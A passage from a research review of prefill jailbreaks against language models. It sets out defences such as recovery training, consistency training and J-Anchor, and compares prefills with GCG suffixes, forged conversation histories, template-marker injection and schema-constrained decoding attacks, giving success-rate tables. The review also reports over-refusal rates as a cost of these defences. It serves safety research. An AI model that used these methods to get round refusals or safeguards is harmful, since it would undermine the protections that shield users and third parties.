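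The protection gained from retraining may also be easy to undo. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, 50 steps of training on harmless instructions lowered the retrained Gemma 2's refusal rate after 100 forced tokens from 90% to 10%. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) describes a method for restoring safety after such training, but prefill attacks still succeeded 44.5% of the time on the restored model.

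A defence can also look effective because the model refuses too much. Researchers test for this over-refusal with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to shoot a good portrait. XSTest, a common test set, contains 250 such requests. According to *Any-Depth Alignment*, recovery training often makes models refuse harmless requests at double-digit rates, but its figures for Gemma 2 show refusals on XSTest falling slightly, from 14.0% to 12.8%. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the XSTest refusal rate rose from 7.6% to 10.0% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.0% to 9.2% on Qwen3.5-4B. The rate on OKTest, another set of harmless requests, fell slightly for both models. Any increase in over-refusal therefore seems modest on these models.

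### Showing the model examples in the prompt

Retraining is unnecessary if examples in the prompt can teach the same behaviour. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*. They placed several harmful questions with example answers before the user's request. In one version, every answer was a plain refusal, while in the other, the answers began by agreeing, then used the word "However" and refused.

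The table shows success rates for a six-token prefill, as judged by a language model. The last version used several answers that changed course at different points. SorryBench is a set of 450 requests covering 45 topics.

| Model | AdvBench, no examples | AdvBench, plain refusals | AdvBench, agreement then refusal | SorryBench, no examples | SorryBench, agreement then refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
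| Falcon 7B | 86.7% | 28.3% | 0.2% | 69.6% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 22.3% | 1.0% | 42.0% | 37.3% |
| Vicuna 7B | 92.5% | 93.7% | 15.0% | 68.2% | 62.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 95.4% | 93.3% | 63.1% | 74.7% | 71.6% |

Examples of plain refusals helped little on most of these models, probably because they show how to open a reply and the attacker has already written the opening. Examples that change course worked far better on AdvBench but made little difference on SorryBench, except with Falcon. Xue and colleagues suggest that how well the defence works depends on how closely the examples resemble the request.

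A longer prefill also raised the attack's success rate on Mistral, from 24.8% with four forced tokens to 65.6% with eight, even with the better examples in the prompt.

The researchers combined the prefill with three known jailbreak prompts, which use role-play or tell the model not to refuse. On 100 requests, this raised the success rate against the better examples from 10% to 72–78% on Vicuna 7B, and from 0% to 30–59% on Llama 3.1 8B. They did not search for an attack on this particular defence.

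The examples also made most of the models refuse many harmless requests, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. This is the main reason Xue and colleagues conclude that the defence has a drawback. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the defence works only if the attacker cannot delete the examples from the prompt.

### Training the model to ignore the forced opening

Consistency training teaches a model to behave the same way with and without misleading text. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied it to prefills.

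Their most successful method first runs the original model on a harmful request with no prefill and records its probabilities for the first token of the reply. If the model would refuse, most of the probability is on the first word of a refusal. The researchers then add a forced opening and train the model, by minimising the KL divergence, to give those same probabilities at every position in the opening. The model should then be as likely to begin a refusal after any number of forced words as at the start of its reply. Recovery training has a similar aim but uses written refusals as its targets.

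Other versions of consistency training match the model's internal states instead of its output. These failed because later tokens don't affect the internal states of earlier ones. A prefill comes after the prompt, so the prompt's states are the same with or without it, and the training has nothing to correct.

Gautam and colleagues trained models on ClearHarm requests, with 23 kinds of prefill based on the strategies in Struppek and colleagues' study. They then tested the models on 50 new pairs of AdvBench requests and prefills. They measured the prefill attack rate, which is the share of requests a model complies with after a prefill minus the share it complies with when there is no prefill. The rate fell from 52% to 0% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 36% to 0% on Gemma 3 27B.

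A score of zero on this measure means the prefill made no difference, so a model that always complied would also score zero. To avoid that outcome, the researchers included ordinary refusals in the training. The test was also small. Even with no successes in 50 independent attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. The test prefills came from an existing collection, so nobody had designed them to defeat the new training.

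Llama 3.1's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 59.4% to 58.6%. This is good evidence that the model kept its knowledge, but MMLU doesn't measure whether the model now refuses harmless requests more often.

### Restoring the refusal while the model is running

Two other defences intervene while the model generates its reply, without changing its parameters. Both rely on the finding that a model's internal states can still indicate harm after it has stopped refusing.

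*Any-Depth Alignment* describes software that periodically copies the unfinished reply, inserts the marker that normally starts a new reply, and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If the model starts to refuse, the software stops the original reply. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%, even after 500 forced tokens. A second version applies a simple classifier to the model's internal state at the inserted marker. It stopped nearly all harmful replies from open models after up to 2,500 forced tokens.

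J-Anchor, the defence that Yang and colleagues published in 2026, tries to keep the refusal signal from fading in the first place. It works in three steps:

1. Just before the reply begins, it measures how strongly the model's internal state points to words of refusal and words of harm. If both signals are close to their usual level for harmless requests, it does nothing more.
2. Otherwise, it takes the stronger signal, multiplies it by two or three depending on the model, and uses the result as a target.
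3. As the model reads each forced token and writes each new one, J-Anchor compares the refusal signal with the target and adds back what is missing. Once the model is writing freely, it does this only if the signal has fallen below its original level.

The table shows the range of attack success rates across three sets of requests and the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model refused.

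| Model | Short opening, no defence | Short opening, J-Anchor | 500 tokens, no defence | 500 tokens, J-Anchor | XSTest refusals, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1–65.2% | 0–3.8% | 88.0–90.4% | 0–2.5% | 7.6%, 7.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 80.5–89.0% | 0–0.6% | 90.6–94.0% | 0% | 12.0%, 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.2–79.0% | 0–0.3% | 83.0–91.7% | 0–1.0% | 6.0%, 6.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.7–82.0% | 0–5.0% | 81.8–90.7% | 1.0–11.5% | 4.0%, 5.6% |

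On OKTest, refusals rose by between 0.7 and 5.3 percentage points. Math scores stayed close to normal because J-Anchor usually did not intervene on those questions. When the researchers removed the first-step check, Qwen3.5-4B's score on MATH-500 fell from 87% to 43%.

The results on Gemma 4 are harder to interpret because pushing the model's internal state in random directions also cut the success rate, from 82.7% to 0.3% on one set of requests. Almost any disturbance may have been enough to stop that model from answering harmfully. On the other three models, random changes worked much less well than restoring the refusal signal.

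The comparison with the two versions of *Any-Depth Alignment* depends heavily on the judge. Yang and colleagues found that, with the classifier version, Gemma 4 refused 60.4% of XSTest requests according to one judge and 12.8% according to another. *Any-Depth Alignment* itself reports 0.4% for the older Gemma 2.

Yang and colleagues did not test forced openings designed to defeat J-Anchor. They did test three kinds of attack on Qwen3.5-4B that work through the user's message, with no forced opening. These attacks were developed against the undefended model and then reused unchanged on the defended one. J-Anchor cut GCG's success rate from 32% to 1%, but PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request, still succeeded 21% of the time, down from 58%.

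In one further test, the attacker did respond to the defended model, over a conversation of up to ten turns. The attack succeeded on 7% of requests with J-Anchor and 28% without it. Adding 500 forced tokens raised these rates to 14% and 89%. In the forced-token test, J-Anchor never switched on in 16 of 100 conversations, and 13 of those 16 ended in a harmful reply, compared with one of the other 84. An attacker who knew about the defence would therefore probably try to make the request look harmless at the start, and the 14% may underestimate how often that would work.

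Anyone who runs the model locally can also switch off J-Anchor or the inserted markers. *Any-Depth Alignment* acknowledges this and recommends its method for models that providers run on their own servers. The effects of training are harder to remove, but retraining or abliteration could still get around them. So none of these defences makes a model withstand a forced opening whoever the attacker is.

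### Whether attacks through the input exploit the same weakness

The main objection to testing models with forced openings is that someone typing into a chat website cannot create one. Long ones are even further from ordinary use. To obtain 500 tokens of a harmful answer, the researchers needed another model that would write it, and an attacker with such a model could use it to generate the rest.

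Supporters of the test reply that an attack through the input can bring the model to the same point. If m is the user's message, the chance of getting a harmful answer by way of a compliant opening is

p(opening | m) × p(harmful continuation | m, opening)

A prefill test sets the first factor, the probability that the model produces the opening, to 1 and measures the second, the probability that the model continues from it. If training made the second factor close to zero for every message, it would not matter how an attacker obtained the opening. But a prefill test normally states the request plainly, while an attack through the input changes the message m, which appears in both factors. A model that stops after a forced opening when the request is plain might still continue when the request is disguised.

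Results from recovery training support part of this view. The training lowered the success rate of GCG on AdvBench from 65.6% to 19.0%, and that of varied sampling on another set from 84.3% to 1.0%, although neither attack forces any part of the model's response. Both attacks must have depended partly on the model's tendency to continue whatever it had started.

GCG attacks did not depend only on producing a compliant opening. After recovery training, GCG still succeeded on 18.4% of HEx-PHI requests, while forced openings succeeded on less than 5%. If the suffix only produced a compliant opening, it should have done no better than supplying harmful text directly. The suffix stays in the prompt for the whole reply and may keep influencing it, though the openings in the two tests also differed.

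Results on disguised requests are stronger evidence that resisting a forced opening is not equivalent to resisting an attack through the prompt. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports results for AutoDAN, an attack that rewrites the prompt in readable language. It succeeded 92% of the time on the original Gemma 2 and 94% on the version with recovery training, even though that training had greatly improved the model's resistance to forced openings. Passing a prefill test is therefore poor evidence that a model can resist a well-disguised request.

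In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) respond to shallow alignment by using the opening of the reply for defence, instead of training the model to recover later. They study attacks spread over several harmless-looking messages and argue that these work by making a compliant opening the natural next step in the conversation. Their model must start each reply by assessing what the user wants and writing down whether it will comply or refuse. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for deciding correctly in the last turn.

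Across five sets of conversations, the average share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% on Qwen3-8B. On a set of human-written attacks, the share on Llama rose less, from 38.0% to 58.5%. Over-refusal increased much more than with J-Anchor. Refusals of XSTest requests rose from 10.0% to 20.4% on Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% on Qwen.

Ma and colleagues also found that forcing the decision to refuse made the reply safe in every case, even before training. Because the reply depends on that decision, an attacker who controls the output prefix could write the assessment and a decision to comply. Struppek and colleagues used a forged safety assessment in a similar attack on gpt-oss-120b. A defence that relies on the model writing its own opening can therefore protect users of a chat website from attacks through the input, but it leaves the model exposed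 wherever a caller can supply that opening.

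## How much writing the opening adds to changing the input

An attacker who can write the opening of a reply can almost always write the user's message as well. The benefit of also controlling the opening is therefore how much better the best attack using both works than the best attack using the message alone. Most studies instead compare a prefill on a plainly worded request with a suffix search on the same request, so the attacker uses only one kind of control at a time.

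### Splitting the probability of success

For a request x, a suffix s and a target opening a, the chance of a harmful reply is

P(harm | x, s) = P(a | x, s) × P(harm | x, s, a) + P(other | x, s) × P(harm | x, s, other)

where "harm" means that a judge counts the reply as harmful, and "other" covers every reply that does not begin with a. A prefill on the plain request succeeds with probability P(harm | x, a).

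In the earlier bread example, a suffix gave the opening "Here is the recipe" a probability of 0.487. Suppose the model gives the recipe in 80% of replies that start this way and in 2% of all others. The suffix then succeeds with probability

0.487 × 0.8 + 0.513 × 0.02 = 0.40

Suppose also that a prefill with the same opening, and no suffix, succeeds 70% of the time. The prefill succeeds more often because the suffix produces the opening in only about half of replies. A suffix that produced the opening in more than about 87% of replies would beat the prefill.

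The suffix can do better than a prefill after the opening (80% against 70%) because it is still in the prompt, while a prefill leaves the plain request unchanged. The suffix may change how the model interprets the request or make the model answer in another language or format.

In this example, an attacker who used both the suffix and the prefill would succeed 80% of the time. Adding the prefill to the suffix attack would raise its success rate from 40% to 80%, while adding the suffix to the prefill attack would raise its rate only from 70% to 80%. How much an attacker gains by writing the opening therefore depends on how well the attack through the message already works.

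For any one message, the success rate is an average over all the openings the model could write, weighted by how likely it is to write each one. At least one opening must succeed at least as often as that average, so an attacker who finds and prefills it does at least as well as by sending the message alone. However, a badly worded prefill can do worse than no prefill.

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis note that suffix attacks sometimes succeed even though the model never writes the target opening. They consider two explanations for how suffixes work. The suffix may get the model to write the opening, which then leads it to answer. Or the search for a suffix may happen to find tactics that people already use by hand, such as role-play or a change of language, and the target opening serves only as a rough measure of how likely the model is to comply. They suspect that each explanation is right some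 of the time. When the search has found such a tactic, a prefill cannot fully replace the suffix.

### When a more likely opening does not help

Zhu and colleagues replaced GCG's standard target opening with ones selected for each model and request. They also lengthened the suffix from 20 to 40 tokens, which gives the search more freedom and so should make the target opening more likely. The table shows how often the model gave a full answer.

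| Model | Standard opening, 20 tokens | Standard opening, 40 tokens | Selected opening, 20 tokens | Selected opening, 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.0% | 26.1% | 24.0% | 38.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.8% | 16.4% | 54.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% | 16.5% | 45.0% | 53.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.2% | 9.5% | 42.0% | 51.0% |

With the standard opening, the longer suffix doubled the success rate on Llama 2, where most failures were outright refusals. It made little difference on the three newer models, which often wrote the opening and then stopped or went off topic. With the selected openings, the longer suffix helped on all four models.

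The standard opening worked little better as a prefill than as a target for GCG, so an attacker who used it on these models would have gained little from being able to write it directly into the output.

An opening that works well as a prefill also tends to work well as a target for a search. Zhu and colleagues prefilled openings after three kinds of simple prompt: the request alone, the request with an instruction to begin in a certain way, and the request with a suffix not yet improved by a search. For each kind, success with the prefill correlated with the success of the finished attack across four models and 50 requests. This suggests that the same openings are strong with and without a suffix, though a suffix may still make all of them somewhat stronger.

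Attackers limited to the user's message can also drop the original request, an option many comparisons leave out. On Llama 2, 40 searched tokens placed after the request succeeded 38.6% of the time with a selected opening as the target. The same number of tokens succeeded 72.6% of the time when they made up the whole message. Zhu and colleagues suggest that starting a message with the harmful request makes the model more likely to refuse. A prefill attack on a plain request has the same disadvantage.

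### Moving the same text into the reply

A more direct test keeps the attacker's words fixed and changes only their position. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Output Prefix Jailbreaks*, using text that a chatbot could plausibly have written. They asked the model how it would begin a helpful answer, collected 20 templates, and inserted the action from each harmful request into each one. For the bread recipe, the result might be "There are several ways to bake bread. One common method is".

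They then placed this text either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the reply, changing only whether it came before or after the marker that opens the reply. For comparison, they also told the model in the user's message how to begin. They used AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful requests.

| Model and requests | Text at end of message | Instruction on how to begin | Text as prefill | Prefill, with the question replaced |
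|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MaliciousInstruct | 2% | 4% | 48% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B, AdvBench | 1% | 3% | 52% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5, MaliciousInstruct | 0% | 3% | 2% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5, AdvBench | 1% | 4% | 2% | 38% |

The paper's headline comparison on Llama 3 is 69% for the output prefix against 2% for the input suffix. But its detailed results show that the 69% came from a version of the attack that also replaced the user's question with a neutral instruction. The prefill alone reached 48%. Moving the same words from the input suffix to the output prefix therefore adds 46 points on MaliciousInstruct and 51 on AdvBench, which are still very large gains.

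Replacing the question added another 21 points on MaliciousInstruct and 6 on AdvBench. As in the experiments with whole messages, the attack worked better when the user's turn no longer contained the plain request.

On GPT-3.5, the change of position made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a content filter that reads the user's question, but they may never have had a real prefill. They ended the list of messages with an assistant message, and Andriushchenko and colleagues say that OpenAI's API did not offer prefilling. The service probably treated the text as a finished earlier reply and started a new one. If so, the 38% and 53% in the last column measure an attack through a forged conversation history, which is a form of input.

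Wang and colleagues attribute the effect on Llama 3 to attention. In every layer after the first, the model attended much more to the text when it was part of the reply. This does not prove that the attention caused the harmful answer, since models often attend strongly to nearby text. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested the cause directly and reports that blocking the early reply's attention to the prefill raised refusals by 21 percentage points, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere did not have this effect. A base model depended on the prefill in the same way, which suggests that prefills work largely through a model's ordinary tendency to continue the text just before it.

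### Prefills against searched and rewritten messages

Text that an attacker writes for the reply may make a weak input attack when moved to the user's message. Wang and colleagues also compared their prefill with GCG and AutoDAN, which search for a message suited to each request. The table gives success rates on AdvBench, as judged by a trained classifier.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
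| Llama 2 7B | 42% | 43% | 45% |
| Llama 2 13B | 21% | 23% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 7% | 52% |

The prefill beat the best search by only two points on the smaller Llama 2, but by 45 points on Llama 3. The gap on the smaller Llama 2 depends on how success is judged. When success was judged by the absence of refusal phrases, GCG scored 50%, AutoDAN 61% and the prefill 99%. This check overstates how well prefills work, because a reply that starts by agreeing may drift off topic without ever using a refusal phrase.

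Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite. The latest version of their study, *Prefill-Level Jailbreak*, covers fourteen models. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis cite it for success rates above 99% on several of them, including closed models that accept prefills. Those rates come from adaptive prefills, which another language model refines. The first version covers six models and compares a fixed prefill with ReNeLLM, an input-only attack in which a language model rewords the request and hides it inside another task, such as completing code.

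On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first version gives these success rates:

- **Fixed prefill:** 4%
- **ReNeLLM:** 64%
- **Both together:** 74%

Here the attacker gained far more from changing the message than from writing the opening. Adding the prefill to ReNeLLM raised the success rate by 10 points, while adding ReNeLLM to the prefill raised it by 70 points. Evidently the model could still refuse after a forced opening when it recognised the request, but it often failed to recognise requests that ReNeLLM had disguised. Andriushchenko and colleagues had earlier found a milder version of this pattern in Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

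The 4% result comes from one fixed phrase. A better prefill might have done much more, since wording strongly affected success in the tests by Struppek and colleagues. The 10-point gain from combining the attacks is therefore closer to a minimum for what control of the opening could add on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Still, the result clearly shows that writing the opening is not always the stronger attack.

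### Three simple prefills

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis asked how much an unskilled attacker could gain by rewording a prefill. They tried three versions on the first 100 AdvBench requests: the standard agreement, the same agreement followed by a colon and a line break, and the subject of the request written as a title. They used Gemma 3 27B to judge the replies and counted a request as jailbroken if any of the three versions worked.

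At least one prefill succeeded on 22% of requests on Gemma 7B, 90% on Llama 3.1 8B and 99% on Qwen3-8B. These rates were up to 82 percentage points higher than GCG's, which the researchers ran separately on each request. On Gemma and Llama, GCG succeeded about as often as the plain request.

Most of the prefill attack's advantage over GCG does not come from having three tries instead of one. Even the weakest of the three prefills beat GCG on every model in a single try. The extra tries mattered most on Llama, where the combined success rate was 13 points above that of the best single prefill. On Gemma and Qwen, one prefill alone succeeded almost as often as all three combined.

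Small changes in wording could matter as much as changing the attacker's access. On Qwen, the standard agreement succeeded on 61% of requests, and adding the colon and line break raised this to 98%, but the same addition did not help on Llama. The researchers suggest that models resist openings that look unlike their usual replies. None of the three models normally begins an answer with the first word of the standard agreement, even when the request is harmless.

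Gemma resisted for a different reason. It often wrote or accepted the agreement and then refused in the next sentence, which sometimes made the reply incoherent. P(harm | x, a) was therefore low, so guaranteeing the opening could not help an attacker much.

The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage over GCG. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis limited the suffix to ten tokens, half the usual length, and stopped a search after 100 rounds without improvement. They note that published success rates for GCG on Llama 2 7B range from 23.7% to 88%, and that theirs is at the low end. Nguyen and colleagues got higher rates with GCG on Qwen3-8B, but even by their more lenient judge, GCG scored 25 points below the combined prefills, on different requests.

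### A searched string inside the reply

The same researchers then combined the two kinds of attack. In what they call sockpuppetting, a GCG search chooses a string that the attacker places at the start of the reply. The model's next words should then be the target opening. In Carlini and colleagues' notation, the model continues from

P_pre ‖ X ‖ P_post ‖ s

where X is the plain request and s is the searched string. An ordinary suffix would be part of X. This design should isolate the value of position, because the search method is the same in both places.

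Dotsinski and Eustratiadis searched for one string that worked on 25 requests, then tested it on the next 100. With a normal search on Llama, a string in the reply succeeded on 3 of the 100 requests, fewer than a string in the user's message.

A slower search built a string in the reply by optimising one token, using the result as the starting point for two, and continuing up to ten. The resulting string succeeded on 71 of 100 requests on Llama, 64 percentage points more than the normal GCG search in the user's message. The researchers think that text in the reply has to be coherent to work, because the model treats it as the start of its own answer, and that adding one token at a time keeps the string coherent.

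A change to the target opening might explain the gain on Llama. Extra computation alone does not, since the slower search did no better than the normal one in the user's message. Sockpuppetting had failed with the standard target because the search could not find a string that led naturally into a new sentence. So the researchers removed the agreement from the target and made it begin with a full stop, which let the searched string supply the agreement. The GCG attacks in the main comparison kept the standard target.

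A further experiment used the new target for the slower search in the user's message. On Qwen, the attack's success rate rose from 1% to 57%, although the 1% probably reflects a failed search. The attack now matched sockpuppetting on Gemma, but sockpuppetting still did clearly better on Qwen.

The paper gives two conflicting accounts of the results on Llama, the model with the 64-point gain. According to the main text, the slower GCG search with the new target does as well as sockpuppetting, or nearly as well, which would mean that position hardly mattered. According to the appendix, the new target had almost no effect on Llama, which would mean that most of the gain came from position. The 64 points are therefore not a reliable estimate of how much writing in the reply adds.

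On Llama and Qwen, the single searched string meant for all requests also did worse than the best simple prefill written for each request. On Gemma, the string did better, reaching 31% compared with 22% for the best prefill. Searching for an opening may therefore be worthwhile mainly against models that resist simple prefills.

### Tries, computing time and the choice of input attack

Giving one attack more tries than another can change which succeeds more often. In the bread example, the suffix succeeds 40% of the time and the prefill 70%. If tries are independent, three tries with the suffix have a 78% chance of at least one success, which beats one try with the prefill. Struppek and colleagues gave plain requests and prefills the same number of tries, but did not include a suffix search or a disguised request. Wang and colleagues allowed one reply per request in their main tests. When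 they tried four different prefills per request, their success rate rose above 90% on both Llama 2 models.

Prefills take much less computing time than searches, so an attacker who can write the opening would have little reason to start with a search. For 100 requests on Llama 3, Wang and colleagues needed 15.6 hours with GCG, 13.8 hours with AutoDAN and less than seven minutes with prefills. In the study by Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, GCG took about 64 hours on an A100 graphics processor for 100 requests on each of three models, while the whole prefill experiment took about seven hours, including the judging. Finding one sockpuppetting string for each model took 119 hours in total.

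This advantage is much smaller against a disguised request, which a person or another language model can write quickly. An attacker can also reuse a finished suffix without running another search if it works on other requests. None of these studies compares prefills, searches and disguises using the same amount of computation.

The position of the searched tokens within the user's message may also affect the comparison. *SlotGCG* reports that a model's vulnerability depends strongly on this position, and Eddoubi and colleagues found that GCG sometimes works better with its tokens before the request. A study that tests only suffixes can therefore underestimate what an attacker could do through the message, and so overestimate what control of the opening adds.

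Most of the models in these direct comparisons are also small or old. The Llama, Gemma and GPT-3.5 models date from 2022 to 2024, and Qwen3-8B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the first half of 2025. Adding a prefill could be more or less useful on newer models. Copied GCG suffixes rarely work on recent closed models, which would make a prefill more useful, but Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never complied after a prefill, which would make it less useful.

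## Whether a chat user can gain the same control by other means

The two threat models differ less than they seem to if an attacker who cannot supply a prefill can get nearly the same control by other means. Researchers have tried four: asking the model to begin with certain words, imitating the template's markers inside the user's message, inventing earlier replies by the model, and restricting what the reply may contain.

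### Asking the model to begin with given words

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls the simplest method prefix injection. The user adds an instruction to the request, telling the model to start its reply with a given phrase. For the bread recipe, the phrase might be a cheerful promise to provide it. Despite the name, the user adds text only to their own message, not to the reply, so a filter can scan the instruction and the model can decline to follow it.

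The researchers assumed an attacker who uses a chat interface and cannot change the system prompt or the message history. They attributed the method's success to a conflict in the model's training. Developers train models to follow harmless instructions, and an instruction to start with a friendly phrase looks harmless. Once the model has written the phrase, a refusal is unlikely to follow, as with a prefill.

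The researchers tested 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests and judged the replies by hand. Base64, another method in the table, rewrites text as a string of seemingly random letters and digits.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Instruction to begin with "Hello!" | 6% | 0% |
| Instruction to begin with an agreeing phrase | 22% | 0% |
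| Instruction to avoid the usual words of refusal | 25% | 16% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Agreeing phrase, no refusal words and Base64 | 56% | 66% |

On GPT-4, the agreeing phrase worked on seven requests and the neutral greeting on two, which suggests that the phrase's content mattered, though these counts are small. The phrase alone never worked on Claude. The strongest combination, which also restricted the style and format of the answer, succeeded on 93% of 317 further requests on GPT-4 and 87% on Claude. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests whether techniques that a model resists one at a time can succeed together.

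Zou and colleagues described asking a model to begin its answer with agreement as "only marginally successful", and Wang and colleagues found that on Llama 3 it was far less effective than a prefill. The models they tested all date from 2024 or earlier. The instruction has remained useful as part of longer prompts, such as the one Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote by hand.

### Imitating the template's markers

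Models learn to follow a chat template, but users don't have to. *ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which the user's text continues past the end of the user's message, adding the marker that opens the reply and the first words of a compliant answer. If the model receives real markers rather than ordinary text, the sequence is the same as one with a prefill, and the user fully controls the opening of the reply.

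A role marker is usually a reserved token with its own number in the vocabulary. When a user types the characters that spell out a marker, the software that turns text into tokens can produce either the reserved token, which the model receives as a real marker, or ordinary tokens. A provider can stop the attack by removing such strings from users' text or by always converting them to ordinary tokens, which leaves them as text inside the user's message. In both cases, the provider's own marker still opens the reply.

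The high success rates in *ChatBug* do not show that users can get past this step. On the four open-weight models, the researchers could write the whole sequence themselves. Anthropic's API accepted prefills at the time, so the Claude results probably measure ordinary prefill attacks. The table gives success rates on AdvBench, as judged by a safety classifier.

| Model | Plain request | Markers removed | General agreement | Agreement naming the request |
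|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 89.4% | 88.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 83.8% | 53.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 12.7% | 36.4% | 20.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 84.2% | 93.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 76.9% | 51.0% | 58.1% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.1% | not tested | 83.5% | 83.1% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.0% | not tested | 8.5% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | not tested | 24.2% | 11.0% |

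Removing the markers also weakened refusals, even when the attacker supplied none of the reply. On Llama 3, removing them raised the attack success rate from zero to 50%, while replacing them with another developer's markers raised it only to 0.2%. The model apparently needed a recognisable chat format to refuse, though not necessarily its own. Someone typing into a chat website cannot remove the markers, and the researchers could not remove them through the Gemini and Claude APIs.

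Training on examples of these attacks reduced the success of request-specific openings on Vicuna from 88.5% to 6.4%. The model's score on a test of chat quality fell from 6.28 to 6.02 out of ten. The test used the same kinds of attack as the training data, so the result is weak evidence of how well the training works against new kinds.

*Virtual Context* (2024) describes a version that works entirely through the user's message, which contains special tokens followed by the start of a compliant answer. This is closer to what a chat user could try, but it still works only if the service lets those tokens through.

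A model can mistake a user's text for its own reasoning even when the text contains no special tokens. In a weblog post about research on role confusion, the software developer Simon Willison describes text that imitates a model's reasoning about its safety policy. The invented policy allows a harmful request under an absurd condition, such as the user wearing green, and models such as gpt-oss-20b could accept this as a reason to comply. When the researchers reworded the text to look less like the model's reasoning but kept its meaning, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. Removing special tokens does not stop this attack because it uses none. However, the model still writes the whole reply and can still refuse.

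### Inventing earlier replies

Many developer APIs keep no record of a conversation. The customer's software sends the full history with each new message, so that history can include replies the model never gave. *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) describes the Context Compliance Attack, which exploits this. The attacker invents a reply in which the model discusses the forbidden subject and offers further details, then adds a user message that accepts the offer. In the bread example, the model appears to have discussed baking and offered the recipe, and the user has said yes.

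The invented reply ends with the marker that closes an assistant message. The user's "yes" and the marker that opens a new reply come next. The model then generates the whole new reply, so it can still begin with a refusal. The forged history changes the probability of every token in that reply, whereas a prefill supplies the first tokens, so their probabilities no longer affect how likely the full reply is.

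Russinovich and Salem tested 11 tasks, ranging from weapons instructions to an angry rant about inflation. They tried each task up to five times and checked the replies by hand. At least one try succeeded on all 11 tasks for both Llama 3.1 models and Gemini 2 Flash, on ten for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on nine for GPT-4.5 and on six for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. They gave no results for plain requests, so it is unclear how much of this success came from the invented reply.

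Both Llama 2 models resisted an invented past agreement on every task, but extended prefills usually worked on the smaller one in the study by Vega and colleagues. The requests differed, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that a model can reject an invented agreement and still continue a prefilled opening.

Later researchers adopted the attack as a standard test. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) uses other language models to write the invented question and answer, and again ends the history with the user's approval. *Sockpuppeting*, a report on prefill attacks by the security company TrendAI, recommends that services check the order of messages. A check that only rejects conversations ending in an assistant message would stop a prefill but not this forged history, which ends with a user message. To prevent forgery, the provider must store or authenticate the earlier replies.

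A user who cannot edit the history can paste an invented dialogue into a single message. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) compares this with supplying the same content as separate invented turns. The separate turns worked best, but the single message still did far better than the direct request, succeeding on average 73.5% of the time by the looser of two thresholds and 29.0% by the stricter one. Much of the effect therefore came from the invented scenario, which a chat user can write, and the rest came from presenting part of it as the model's own words.

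### Restricting what the reply may contain

Programs that read a model's output often need it in an exact format. Many APIs therefore let the caller supply a schema, which lists the fields of a JSON record and their permitted values, or a grammar, which defines the permitted text more generally. At each step, software blocks every token that could not lead to a valid output. This is called constrained decoding.

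If A is the set of permitted tokens at position t, the model's probability for a token v in A becomes

p(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / Σ p(u | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over every token u in A. All other tokens get a probability of zero. Suppose the forbidden request is for a program that prints a bread recipe. The model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.97, and gives two tokens that could start a program 0.02 and 0.01. A grammar that permits only programs blocks the refusal, and the other two probabilities rise to 0.67 and 0.33.

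If the grammar permits only one token, the software selects it, even if the model gave it a very low probability. A schema can force a whole sentence this way by giving a field a single permitted value. The model then continues from that sentence just as it would after a prefill.

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this on models from several developers in *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025). In their simpler attack, EnumAttack, the user's message is harmless, but fixed fields in the schema make the reply state the harmful request and agree to it. The model then has an open field for its answer. A second attack, DictAttack, scatters the words of the request through the schema, and the user's message includes instructions for reassembling them. The table gives success rates on AdvBench, as judged by GPT-4o. The filter was a safety model that read the schema.

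| Model | Plain request | EnumAttack | EnumAttack with filter | DictAttack | DictAttack with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.2% | 100.0% | 3.4% | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.1% | 99.0% | 3.4% | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5% | 95.8% | 3.3% | 98.5% | 96.8% |

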